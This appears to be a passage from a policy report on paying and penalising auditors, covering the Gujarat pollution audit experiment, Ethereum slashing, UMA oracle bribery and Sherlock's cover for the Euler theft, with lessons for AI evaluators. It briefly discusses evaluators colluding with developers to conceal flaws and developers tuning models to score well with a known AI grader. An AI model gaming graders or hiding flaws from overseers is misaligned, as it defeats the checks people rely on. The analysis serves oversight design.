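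As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board withdraw the firm's certification for false reports. But plants paid $480 per audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800. Some auditors reportedly charged as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

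Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent engineers to repeat auditors' measurements at a sample of plants still under the old system. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and 7% above it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

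The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the engineers' readings didn't. That rules out two innocent explanations, that plants cleaned up just enough to comply or that the government set a limit most plants could narrowly meet, because either would have made the engineers' readings cluster too. Auditors also reported too few very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one.

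### Four changes to the audit

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
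- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat $900 per audit in the first year. That covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. Their colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so they were not competing for the same clients.
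- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Duflo and colleagues expected these parts to work best together. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket the higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant. If checks were the only change, auditors would still gain clients from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

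### Honest reports and cleaner plants

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditors still reported too many plants in the band just below the limit. For particulates, they placed 39% of plants in that band, while the engineers found 14% there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. So the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the new system.

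About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

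The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Their owners had the most to lose from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. An honest evaluation of an AI model will likewise change the developer's behaviour only if a regulator, customer or insurer acts on it.

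The researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, so they can attribute these differences to the new system as a whole. They can't say how much each part contributed, because 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately. In each year, about 30% of plants under the new system submitted no audit, as did a similar share under the old one. Adjusting for the kinds of plants that failed to report did not change the main findings on auditors. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

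### What accuracy pay added

In the first year, auditors' pay did not depend on accuracy, and the researchers had announced no penalty for bad readings. Auditors under the new system still reported more pollution from the start. Random assignment, a fixed fee and the chance of a repeat check therefore had a substantial effect before pay depended on accuracy, though auditors may also have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme.

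Reported pollution at these plants then fell gradually during the first year, relative to plants under the old system, and jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Duflo and colleagues take the jump as evidence that the pay improved reporting. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers introduced accuracy pay at all the plants under the new system at once.

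Other things changed along with the pay. The researchers explained the pay formula by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings, so auditors may have improved because they had seen their scores. The researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of the year, which may have broken up friendly relations with plants. They could measure the jump only in the amount of pollution auditors reported, not in their accuracy, because they had no repeat measurements at the old-system plants until the end of the second year.

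If the pay did cause the jump, a small sum was enough, since the best-paid auditors earned only $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. The sum could be small because the checks were frequent and quick, which fits the incentive model.

The ranking gave half the auditors the top pay rate however accurate they all were, so auditors as a group gained nothing by working harder. Under such a scheme, the handful of organisations that evaluate frontier AI could all agree to put in less effort. Paying everyone who meets a fixed standard avoids this, although the payer then can't know the total cost in advance.

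### A bonus or a forfeit

Auditors were paid a flat $900 in the first year. When their pay depended on accuracy, half of them earned $150 more than that and the rest earned $100 or $200 less. The difference between a bonus and a forfeit matters in some cases, as an invented example for an AI evaluator shows.

Suppose an evaluator receives $1 million for an evaluation, and a second evaluator then repeats part of it. Thorough work passes this check 90% of the time and shallow work 50% of the time, but thorough work costs $200,000 more. If the evaluator earns a $600,000 bonus for passing, thorough work raises its expected pay by 0.4 × $600,000, or $240,000, which more than covers the extra cost. If the evaluator instead forfeits $600,000 for failing, thorough work reduces its expected loss by the same $240,000.

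However, a thorough evaluator expects to earn a total of $1.54 million with the bonus and only $940,000 with the forfeit. It would want a fee of $1.6 million to accept the forfeit as readily as the bonus. Both contracts would then pay $1.6 million for a pass and $1 million for a failure. An evaluator that minds losses more than it values equal gains might work harder under a forfeit, but it would also be more likely to refuse the job. The Gujarat experiment did not compare bonuses with forfeits.

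The choice between a forfeit and a bonus matters most for an evaluator with little capital. If it has only $100,000 left after paying for the work, a forfeit can take no more than that. Thorough work then saves it an expected $40,000, far less than the extra cost. A bonus can still be the full $240,000, because the payer funds it.

The bonus costs whoever funds it an average of $540,000 for each thorough evaluation. The payer could recover some of this by lowering the basic fee. But if the fee falls below the cost of the work, an evaluator that fails the check loses money on the job, as it would under a forfeit. Gujarat's lowest rate, $700, was below the estimated $800 cost of auditing a textile plant, so an auditor that did all the work at such a plant but ranked in the bottom quarter could have lost about $100.

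In both years, more auditors applied to the scheme than it could use, whereas only one auditor used the American biofuel programme that required a reserve. Gujarat's terms were attractive because even the lowest pay rate for accuracy was well above the $480 that plants paid on average under the old system. Applicants also risked only part of a fee, and a repeat check usually came within weeks. An evaluator whose payment is settled that quickly has less reason to hide a mistake it discovers a year later than one whose bond is still at risk.

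### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and repeat checks by academic auditors. The change needed the High Court's consent and took effect in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the study. From then on, software chose the auditor and plants paid a fixed price.

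The board did not adopt accuracy pay, and by 2019 it had not introduced the on-site repeat checks. J-PAL's statement that the board "integrated the tested reforms" therefore overstates what the board did. No official explained the delay to 3ie, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have caused it. The board was stretched. Between 2008 and 2020 the total number of permits it had granted more than tripled, and in 2018 the state abolished 223 of its 728 posts, according to CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the national government's auditor.

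Random assignment lasted at least until 2020, when the board announced that it would again allot auditors "through randomization", as Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) records. But the audit reports were still poor. CAG of India examined the audits of 26 plants from 2017 to 2019 and found air readings that did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six of the reports estimated total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The public could not see the reports, and CAG concluded that the scheme's "very purpose" was defeated.

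This is an imperfect test of the reform without its repeat checks. The 26 plants included refineries, power stations and steelworks, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile mills. Some of the faults, such as keeping the reports secret, had nothing to do with auditors' incentives. But inaccurate readings were among the problems that remained, and the board had dropped the parts of the experiment that would have exposed such readings.

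Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but had not adopted them by 2019. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that call for random assignment of environmental auditors and allow the government to suspend or bar auditors who falsify data. The rules also let companies commission audits themselves, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

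### Repeating an AI evaluation

The Gujarat results support proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund that also assigns them to developers, particularly if the fund checks their work. Random assignment is harder when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they did much the same work. But AI evaluators specialise, and they need time to learn a developer's systems. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

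For a repeat check to be fair, the second evaluator would need the same access as the first, including any internal documents and any version of the model without its safeguards. The developer would also have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first evaluator tested, along with its instructions, filters and tools. Both evaluators would have to follow an agreed test, with the same tasks, number of attempts and scoring.

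They would also have to agree in advance how much two honest results can differ, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. If two evaluators each make 100 attempts, their results will differ by more than ten percentage points about one time in eight by chance. With 1,000 attempts each, that would almost never happen. A penalty for a ten-point difference would therefore punish many honest evaluators if they made only 100 attempts each.

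A check on AI evaluators would have to compare detailed results, such as success rates on particular tasks, as well as final verdicts. Violations were common in Gujarat, so an auditor that always reported compliance soon disagreed with the repeat measurements. But if only one AI system in a hundred has a serious flaw, an evaluator that approves every system without testing any will be right 99 times out of 100. Even with detailed comparisons, two evaluators following the same test can both miss a danger that the test does not cover, and an evaluator paid to match the test has little reason to look further.

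Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have the developer plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and give that copy to the evaluator. This would make flaws common enough to show which evaluators look for them, but it would only work for flaws that someone already knows how to create.

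## Blockchain deposits forfeited for misconduct

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold copies of and extend in batches called blocks. It can penalise the people who check its records using only their signed messages as evidence, whereas in Gujarat someone had to go back to the factory to find out whether an auditor had lied. Anyone can help decide which blocks Ethereum adds by depositing at least 32 ether, its currency, and running software called a validator. This arrangement is called proof of stake, and Ethereum has run a version of it since December 2020. At the end of September 2026 active validators held 43.8 million ether, or 35.9% of all ether, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026).

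### How a validator loses its deposit

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and groups every 32 slots into an epoch. For each slot, the software picks one validator at random to propose a block. Every validator votes once per epoch, naming the block it considers the latest and two checkpoints, which are blocks that mark the start of epochs. The first checkpoint is the source, which the validator treats as agreed, and the second is a later target, which it votes to agree on next. Once validators with two-thirds of the deposited ether have backed two checkpoints in a row, the blocks up to the first of them are final.

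Validators earn new ether for proposing blocks and voting on time, and pay small penalties for missing votes. Destroying part of a deposit, or slashing, is for more serious misconduct. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a guide on Ethereum's website, lists three offences:

- proposing two different blocks for the same slot
- voting for two different candidates for the same block
- casting a vote whose checkpoints "surround" those of another vote, for example by voting from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 4 and also from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3.

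In each case the validator has contradicted itself. Two conflicting versions of the ledger can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits have cast contradictory votes, and slashing makes validators who do this forfeit money from their deposits.

A slashed validator first loses 1/4,096 of its balance under the current rules, in Ethereum's *Electra*. For a deposit of 32 ether, that is about 0.008 ether. Ethereum also expels the validator and locks up the rest of its deposit for about 36 days. Halfway through, on day 18, it takes a second penalty that depends on how many others failed at around the same time:

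penalty = the smaller of B and 3 × S × B / T

B is the validator's balance, S is the combined balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after it was slashed, and T is the total balance of all active validators.

If a single validator with 32 ether contradicts itself and no other does, the second penalty is 3 × 32 × 32 / 43.8 million, or 0.00007 ether, taking T as 43.8 million. Ethereum also charges the validator for missing every vote during the 36 days, even if it votes. *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's technical guide eth2book, put this charge at up to 0.083 ether when validators held about 16 million ether in total. The charge shrinks as that total grows, and the same formula now gives about 0.05 ether. Altogether the validator loses about 0.058 ether, or 0.2% of its deposit, which it would earn back in 25 days at September's yield of 2.63% a year.

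If validators with a tenth of all deposits contradict themselves in the same few weeks, the second penalty rises to 30% of each balance. A validator with 32 ether then loses 9.6 ether, more than 160 times as much as the isolated offender. If validators with a third of the deposits do it, each of them loses everything. The penalty is harshest at that level because validators with a third of the deposits could make two conflicting versions of the ledger final.

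The formula also gives validators a reason to avoid all depending on the same software or hosting company. AI evaluators, too, could all miss a flaw because they use the same test. But the formula would work badly with few evaluators. If five evaluators posted equal deposits, an evaluator that failed alone would lose 60% of its deposit, and two that failed together would each lose their whole deposit. An evaluator that knew another had missed the same flaw would also have more reason to keep quiet.

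### Who gets slashed

Slashing is rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases up to 15 May 2023, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory proposals. Over 80% were detected within ten slots, or two minutes. According to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*, the total had reached 414 by February 2024, out of roughly 1,174,000 validators that had ever made a deposit. By mid-2026, Rated's *Slashings* had recorded 573 in 151 incidents, the largest involving 77 validators.

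Nearly all of these validators seem to have been slashed by accident. Consensys, which runs validators itself, knew of no deliberate case among the first 414. eth2book attributes every known case but one to operators who ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to keep it online if one failed. The machines signed messages separately, and some of the messages conflicted. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from specialist builders to validators.

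One such accident happened on 10 September 2025, when a company called Ankr ran a second copy of its validators during maintenance and Ethereum slashed 39 of them. SSV Labs, which develops software that Ankr was using, reports in its *Post-Mortem* (2025) that its monitors noticed the slashing at 13:17. Ankr shut down the affected machines at about 13:45 and had confirmed the cause by 15:44. By contrast, the EPA took years to establish what Genscape owed for its invalid biofuel credits.

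Until May 2025 the first penalty was much larger, at 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ether for an ordinary validator. Edgington argued for removing it because it only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly. Ethereum then raised the maximum balance from 32 to 2,048 ether so that large operators could merge their validators. At the old rate, one mistake by a validator of the maximum size would have cost 64 ether immediately. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* calculates that it costs 0.5 ether at the new rate.

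The cut allows a rough test of whether larger penalties made operators more careful. Rated counts 92 slashed validators in the year to mid-2026, after the cut, and 50 in the year before. But 50 of the 92 were Ankr's, and without them the count fell from 50 to 42. So making the first penalty 128 times smaller did not visibly lead to more carelessness. However, the numbers are small, and merging validators leaves fewer to slash. Operators also still faced the correlated penalty and expulsion.

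Deliberate attacks have been rare, perhaps because the threat of losing everything deterred them or perhaps because there was little to gain. Solana, another large blockchain, has no automatic slashing. Its community must agree on any penalty, and it had never slashed a validator when Helius, a company that provides services to Solana developers, reviewed its rules. Validators there still mostly followed the rules, perhaps because their earnings depend on the blockchain's reputation.

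### Why Ethereum needs no judge

Each validator signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature. Two signed messages that contradict each other therefore prove the offence. Nobody has to interview witnesses, estimate the damage or decide what a careful validator would have done. The next validator to propose a block can include the two messages in it, and every other computer on the network runs the same check and deducts the same penalty.

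Computer scientists call this property accountable safety. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines it to mean that if the ledger splits into two conflicting final versions, a cryptographic proof identifies at least a set number of the validators responsible, and that the proof has only a negligible chance of identifying an honest one. In the incentive model introduced at the beginning, the chance s of tracing a failure to whoever was responsible is close to 1 for these offences, so exposure can be much smaller. An honest validator also has little reason to refuse the work, because its software can compare each new message with those it has already signed and block any contradiction.

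The proposer who includes the evidence earns a reward, now 1/4,096 of the offender's balance. The code also allows a separate reward for whoever found the evidence, but Ethereum doesn't use it because a proposer could copy someone else's report and claim the money. Volunteers search for contradictions anyway, and eth2book notes that one volunteer is enough.

But Ethereum slashes validators' deposits only when they contradict themselves. A validator that votes once for a bad block loses some rewards, but its deposit is not slashed. *Commitment Attacks* assumes that profit-seeking validators never break a slashing rule, and still finds ways for an attacker to manipulate their votes through the reward system. Under a rule like Ethereum's, an AI evaluator that gave the same wrong answer every time would keep its deposit.

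### Facts from outside the chain

A blockchain can act only on facts its participants can agree on, which mostly means facts already recorded on it. To penalise someone for a wrong statement about the outside world, it needs another source of information, called an oracle. He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, point out that economists often imagine automatic contracts without this limit, acting on any fact as a court could.

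Anyone can propose an answer to a question on UMA's oracle by posting a bond. The answer stands unless someone disputes it within a short window by posting a bond of their own, which sends the question to a vote. The losing side forfeits its bond, and part of it goes to the winner, according to OpenZeppelin (2023), which reviewed UMA's code.

UMA reports that 99.8% of questions never reach a vote, which makes the system cheap. That figure includes any false answers that nobody challenged, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Outsiders can easily check most questions about public events, but few could challenge a false claim about a confidential AI evaluation, however large the reward.

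The voters are people who have deposited UMA's own token, and their influence is proportional to their deposit. They have 24 hours to submit encrypted votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. UMA then rewards those who voted for the winning answer and slashes those who voted for another, because there is no higher authority to consult about which answer is correct. A voter therefore earns money by predicting what other voters will decide, which is usually the truth but need not be.

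In March 2025 this caused a dispute at Polymarket, a betting site that uses UMA to settle its markets. People had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. According to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although neither government had announced an agreement. The market settled as "yes". CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one holder cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes, from three accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result was not what its users expected, but refused refunds.

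Anyone could propose an answer to this question by posting a $750 bond. A trader who had bought "yes" shares at 9 cents stood to gain 91 cents on each, so about $74 worth of shares would bring in as much as the bond. A trader with a larger stake could gain far more from a false settlement than the bond put at risk. The large voter may not have been betting at all, and had only a quarter of the votes, so others must have voted the same way. They did so either because they agreed or because they expected that side to win, and the votes alone can't show which.

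### Bribes that cost nothing

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a way to corrupt voters who earn money by agreeing with the majority. It is known as the P + epsilon attack. Suppose each voter earns $100 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $101 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. Each voter then faces these payments:

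| | The false answer wins | The true answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the false answer | $100 from the system | $101 from the briber |
| Votes for the true answer | Nothing | $100 from the system |

Each voter earns more by voting for the false answer, whatever the others do. If every voter does this, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. With 1,000 voters, the briber only has to make a promise of $101,000 believable, for instance by locking the money in a program that pays out automatically, and then gets it all back.

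Slashing means the briber must promise more, since the bribe must also cover any deposit that voters lose by ending up in the minority, but it doesn't change what the briber pays if the attack succeeds. Encrypting the votes doesn't stop the attack either, because the briber can wait until voters reveal them.

The attack assumes that voters believe the promise and care only about these payments. UMA's voters hold its token, which would lose value if people stopped trusting its answers. That gives a large holder a good reason to refuse, but a small holder loses little when the price falls and can't change the result alone. The allegations in the Polymarket case were about the concentration of votes, not bribery.

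A token vote on whether an AI evaluator had missed a serious flaw would be an attractive target for bribery. In the earlier example of collusion, a developer had to pay the evaluator $4 million to conceal a flaw. If token holders judged the evaluator's work, the developer might be able to bribe them by promising a large sum it would never have to pay. The voters would also know less about the model than the evaluator did, so they would have to guess each other's opinions.

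### Faults that people can see but software cannot prove

EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, has a procedure for faults that are obvious to any observer but that no signed message proves. The system lets validators pledge ether they have already deposited on Ethereum as security for other services. Since April 2025, those services have been able to slash that ether under their own rules. The same deposit can therefore be penalized twice, and Sigma Prime, a security firm, found an error in how EigenLayer's code tracked such cases.

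EigenLayer's 2024 paper on its EIGEN token distinguishes faults that software can prove from "intersubjective" faults, on which all reasonable observers would agree. For example, if an oracle reported that one bitcoin was worth one dollar, no calculation on the blockchain could prove it wrong, but anyone who checked the market would know it was. A vote among EIGEN holders would not help if most of them were responsible for the false report.

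The paper proposes letting people abandon the token. A challenger puts up money and creates a new version of EIGEN in which the offenders' deposits no longer exist. Exchanges, services and holders then decide which version to accept. If they accept the new one, the old one loses its value and the offenders lose their deposits, even if they held a majority. If the accusation is baseless, people ignore the new version and the challenger loses money.

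Solana's community approach is similar, since honest participants would have to agree to restart the network without the offender's deposit. Helius notes that this takes a great deal of coordination. Aztec, another blockchain project, has a more routine procedure for removing inactive validators. The validators chosen to propose blocks vote on individual offences, which they can do because they have seen who failed to take part.

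Everyone can see a bitcoin price at the time, but the public cannot see most of an AI evaluator's work, because the tests take place in private on a model whose internal details are secret. Even with full records, experts may disagree about whether the evaluator should have tried harder to make the model misbehave. The procedure works only if nearly all observers agree, so it would not work for debatable judgments, though a clear fabrication might qualify as an intersubjective fault if the evidence became public.

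### Deposits for checking AI

Several projects have tried to apply these ideas to AI. De Rossi, Crapis and colleagues proposed the ERC-8004 standard in August 2025 to help AI agents deal with strangers over Ethereum. It provides three public registries, for agents' identities, client feedback and validation. In the validation registry, an agent's owner asks a chosen validator to check a piece of work. The owner also records a fingerprint of the relevant data, a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters it. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100 and can link to its evidence.

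The standard suggests that validators could repeat the work with a deposit at risk, supply a mathematical proof or use secure hardware. But the registry holds no deposits and has no slashing rule, leaving both to the services that connect to it. A validator could therefore record a score of 100 without doing any work and lose nothing under the standard. The agent's owner also chooses the validator and so can look for a lenient one, as an auditee can when it chooses its own examiner.

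Bittensor is a network in which validators deposit its token, TAO, and score the output of competing AI models and services. Its consensus rule lowers any score above the level supported by validators with most of the stake. Validators whose scores are out of line earn less, but the rule does not destroy their stake. Because the rule also rewards agreement, some validators copied others' published scores instead of testing anything. Bittensor responded by letting validators hide their scores for a while. That makes copying harder, but an accurate validator can still lose income if the majority is wrong.

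Arun and colleagues took a more exact approach in *Verde* (2025). A client gives the same AI computation to several providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation where they diverged and repeats only that one. The client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest, even if all the others have been bribed.

Ordinary AI computations can give slightly different results on different chips, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that fixes this order, so that honest providers produce identical results. A slashing rule can then treat a mismatch as evidence that at least one provider is at fault. *Verde* provides the test, but a network would still have to collect deposits and attach a penalty for failing it.

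EigenLayer could supply the missing penalty because it already has deposits and working code for slashing them, though each service has to write its own rule for when to slash. Combining *Verde*'s test with EigenLayer's deposits could punish a provider that ran a computation wrongly, but it would not make the computation a good test of whether a model is dangerous.

### Which AI claims software could check

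A statement in an AI evaluation may combine several claims, only some of which software could verify.

| Claim | Can software check it? | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has not signed two conflicting reports on the same test | Yes | The two signed reports |
| The evaluator ran the test on a particular model | Yes, at a cost | A fingerprint of the model, and either a proof or a repeat of the test |
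| Someone else can reproduce the score | Yes, with fixed settings | The same model, questions, random choices and arithmetic |
| The evaluator graded the answers correctly | Only for questions with exact answers | An agreed answer key |
| The test was adequate | No | Expert judgment about what the test left out |
| The model is safe | No | Knowledge of how people will use it and what could go wrong |

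The first claim is the nearest equivalent to Ethereum's rule. If an evaluator signs a report of a serious flaw for the developer and a clean report of the same test for the regulator, anyone who obtains both can prove the deception. A rule against conflicting reports would need to allow corrections, perhaps by numbering each version. Otherwise it would punish honest evaluators for updating their work, much as Ethereum punishes operators for running a backup machine.

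For the second claim, South and colleagues showed in 2024 how a developer could prove a model's score on a set of questions without revealing the model. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model and then a cryptographic proof that this model produced the stated result. Such proofs take far more computing power than the test itself, so they are hard to use on the largest models. Repeating the test is simpler but requires access to the model and the questions. The questions may be confidential because developers could train on them or because they concern weapons.

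Deposits could be fairly small for claims that software can check. Suppose an evaluator saves $200,000 by reporting test runs it never carried out. If a check is certain to expose this, any forfeit above $200,000 makes the fraud unprofitable. If checkers repeat only one evaluation in ten, the forfeit has to exceed $2 million. The earlier example required $10 million or $100 million to deter shallow work that misses flaws, depending on how often the evaluator was blamed.

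Many safety tests ask open-ended questions, and evaluators often use another AI model to grade the answers. Software can confirm that the grader gave an answer a score of 7, but not that the answer deserved it. A developer could also tune its model to get high scores from a known grader, and every step would still pass the software check.

If evaluators could lose money only over claims that software can check, they would have a reason to sell more of those claims and fewer judgments about danger. A developer could then advertise that an evaluator had staked its deposit on the results, and readers might not notice that the deposit covered only the claims software can check.

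Checkable records would still help people judge the harder claims. If an evaluator blames a missed flaw on the developer's later changes, fingerprints of the model it tested and the model that caused harm would show whether they were the same. But a court would have to decide whether the evaluator had been careless.

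## Software auditors who covered losses from the bugs they missed

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. Thieves can usually read the code, and nobody can normally reverse a payment, so one mistake may cost depositors everything within minutes. Projects therefore hire outside firms to look for mistakes before a launch or upgrade. An audit also reassures depositors, most of whom can't check the code themselves. The project chooses and pays the auditor, as AI developers do with their evaluators.

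Traditionally, two or three auditors read the code for a few weeks. If someone later steals from the program, the auditors normally owe nothing, because they promised only to review the code. The audit firm Electisec warned in one report that its reviewers had not measured the code against any standard or specification and might have missed ways to attack it. A client that sued over such a report would struggle to show what a careful review should have caught.

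In 2021 Sherlock began selling coverage alongside its audits of blockchain software. If a thief exploited a bug in code that Sherlock had reviewed, Sherlock would pay for some of the loss. Anyone can see on the blockchain when a theft happened and how much was taken, so making auditors pay is easier there than in most industries.

### Investors' money behind the audit

Outside investors supplied the money for Sherlock's coverage. They deposited USDC, a digital token normally worth one dollar, for a fixed term such as six or twelve months. They earned clients' premiums, interest from lending out the deposits, and some of Sherlock's own tokens. In return, Sherlock could take up to half of their deposits to reimburse a client for a theft.

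Sherlock (2022) offered up to $10 million of cover on every audit and told clients that its incentives were therefore "aligned with yours". But the deposits backing this cover belonged to investors, and the auditors mainly risked losing future work. Before its launch, Sherlock had planned to pay its experts well if a client stayed safe and nothing after a large hack. The audit model it announced in August 2022 instead gave the lead auditor high guaranteed pay.

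Outside capital lets a small auditor pay a large claim, but it doesn't make the auditor careful. In an invented example, a shallow review saves an auditor $50,000 but raises the chance of a $4 million claim by two percentage points, an expected cost of $80,000. An auditor that pays its own claims therefore does the thorough review. If investors pay the claims, the auditor gains $50,000 from the shallow review and the investors lose an expected $80,000. Investors would charge a careless auditor more if they could recognise one, but they can't watch the review.

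Investors can still leave after a loss, and Sherlock can't sell cover without them. This gives the company a delayed incentive to care about audit quality, but it then has to create a similar incentive for its reviewers. The capital was also expensive. For September 2022, Sherlock advertised a return of about 15% a year, a third of it in its own tokens, which comes to about $1.5 million a year on a $10 million pool.

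One pool backed several clients, which made each client's cover cheaper but less certain. Sherlock's *Payout Flow* sets a target of no more than half the pool for any single client. A 2022 agreement with the client Rage Trade allowed Sherlock to temporarily reduce the cover if the pool fell below 150% of the agreed amount. Under those terms, Sherlock could reduce $6 million of cover if the pool held less than $9 million of investors' money.

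### The theft from Euler

On 13 March 2023 a thief took about $197 million from Euler, an Ethereum program for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. Euler had gone through ten audits in two years, according to *Euler Finance hacked despite 10 audits in 2 years says CEO*. Euler also offered $1 million to anyone who reported a critical bug.

The thief used a bug that Euler had introduced while repairing another one. In Euler Labs' *War & Peace* (2024), a co-founder recounts how an outside researcher found a minor bug that every earlier auditor had missed. It let someone steal the first deposit in a new market. Euler's repair, which went live by July 2022, included a function that let users donate collateral to Euler's reserves. The function did not check that the donor's remaining collateral still covered the donor's debts.

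Invented figures illustrate the theft. The thief borrows $30 million for the length of one transaction, deposits it in Euler and uses Euler's own lending to build an account with $430 million of collateral and $400 million of debt. Donating $100 million of the collateral leaves the account with $70 million more debt than collateral. To reward anyone who takes over a failing account, Euler lets them assume less debt than the collateral is worth. The thief then uses a second account to take the remaining $330 million of collateral and only $264 million of the debt. The thief withdraws the $66 million difference, repays the $30 million and keeps $36 million. The first account still owes $136 million, which nobody will repay.

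Depositors took false comfort from the number of audits, because an audit covers only the code the auditor received. Omniscia, one of Euler's auditors, said that the faulty function was outside the scope of all its audits. CryptoPotato reports that the bug stayed in place for eight months despite the $1 million reward. Sherlock had reviewed the repair, and Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that the firm took responsibility for missing the bug. Euler's co-founder notes that Sherlock also insured the program and so was "strongly incentivised to get it right".

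Sherlock can send disputed claims to a committee of seven, with a final appeal to UMA's oracle, the token vote behind the Polymarket dispute. It accepted Euler's claim within a day. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Sherlock agreed to pay $4.5 million and had already paid $3.3 million of it. Sherlock said no crypto auditor had previously paid back millions of dollars for a missed vulnerability.

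The payment was 2.3% of the loss. Euler Labs puts the cover at $10 million and The Block at up to $7 million, but Sherlock also limited it to a share of its investors' pool. Sherlock had bought its own cover from Nexus Mutual, whose members pool money against crypto losses and vote on claims. Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* records a $1 million payment to Sherlock. Under Sherlock's rules, its investors bore the remaining amount, about $3.5 million.

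Thorough auditors also miss bugs, so we can't tell from one failure whether Sherlock's reviewers would have done better with their own savings at risk. But the failure does show that a few million dollars of exposure doesn't guarantee a sound review, even of a small fix.

### The thief returns the money

Over the next three weeks the thief gave back nearly everything. Because the price of ether had risen by then, Euler Labs values the returned funds at about $240 million, more than the original loss. CoinDesk's *Euler Finance Lets Users Redeem Recovered Funds Following $200M Theft* (2023) puts them at $223 million on 12 April, when users could begin to claim their shares. The thief told Euler's co-founder that he or she had not really considered claiming the reward for reporting the bug.

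Euler no longer needed Sherlock's payment to repay its users in full. *Plan for Redemption of Euler Funds V2* lists about $4.4 million from Sherlock in Euler's treasury, separately from the funds the thief returned.

Nexus Mutual had paid about $2.4 million directly to people with money in Euler, on condition that they hand over any later reimbursement. Eight of the nine claimants who were later reimbursed agreed to repay Nexus, but the ninth refused to return 199.6 ether. At its last published count, Nexus had recovered 99% of what it had paid in dollar tokens and 32% of what it had paid in ether. An AI evaluator's bond would need a similar rule, in case an investigation clears the evaluator after the beneficiaries have received the money. Nexus's experience suggests holding the money in escrow until the investigation ends.

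### Less cover on stricter terms

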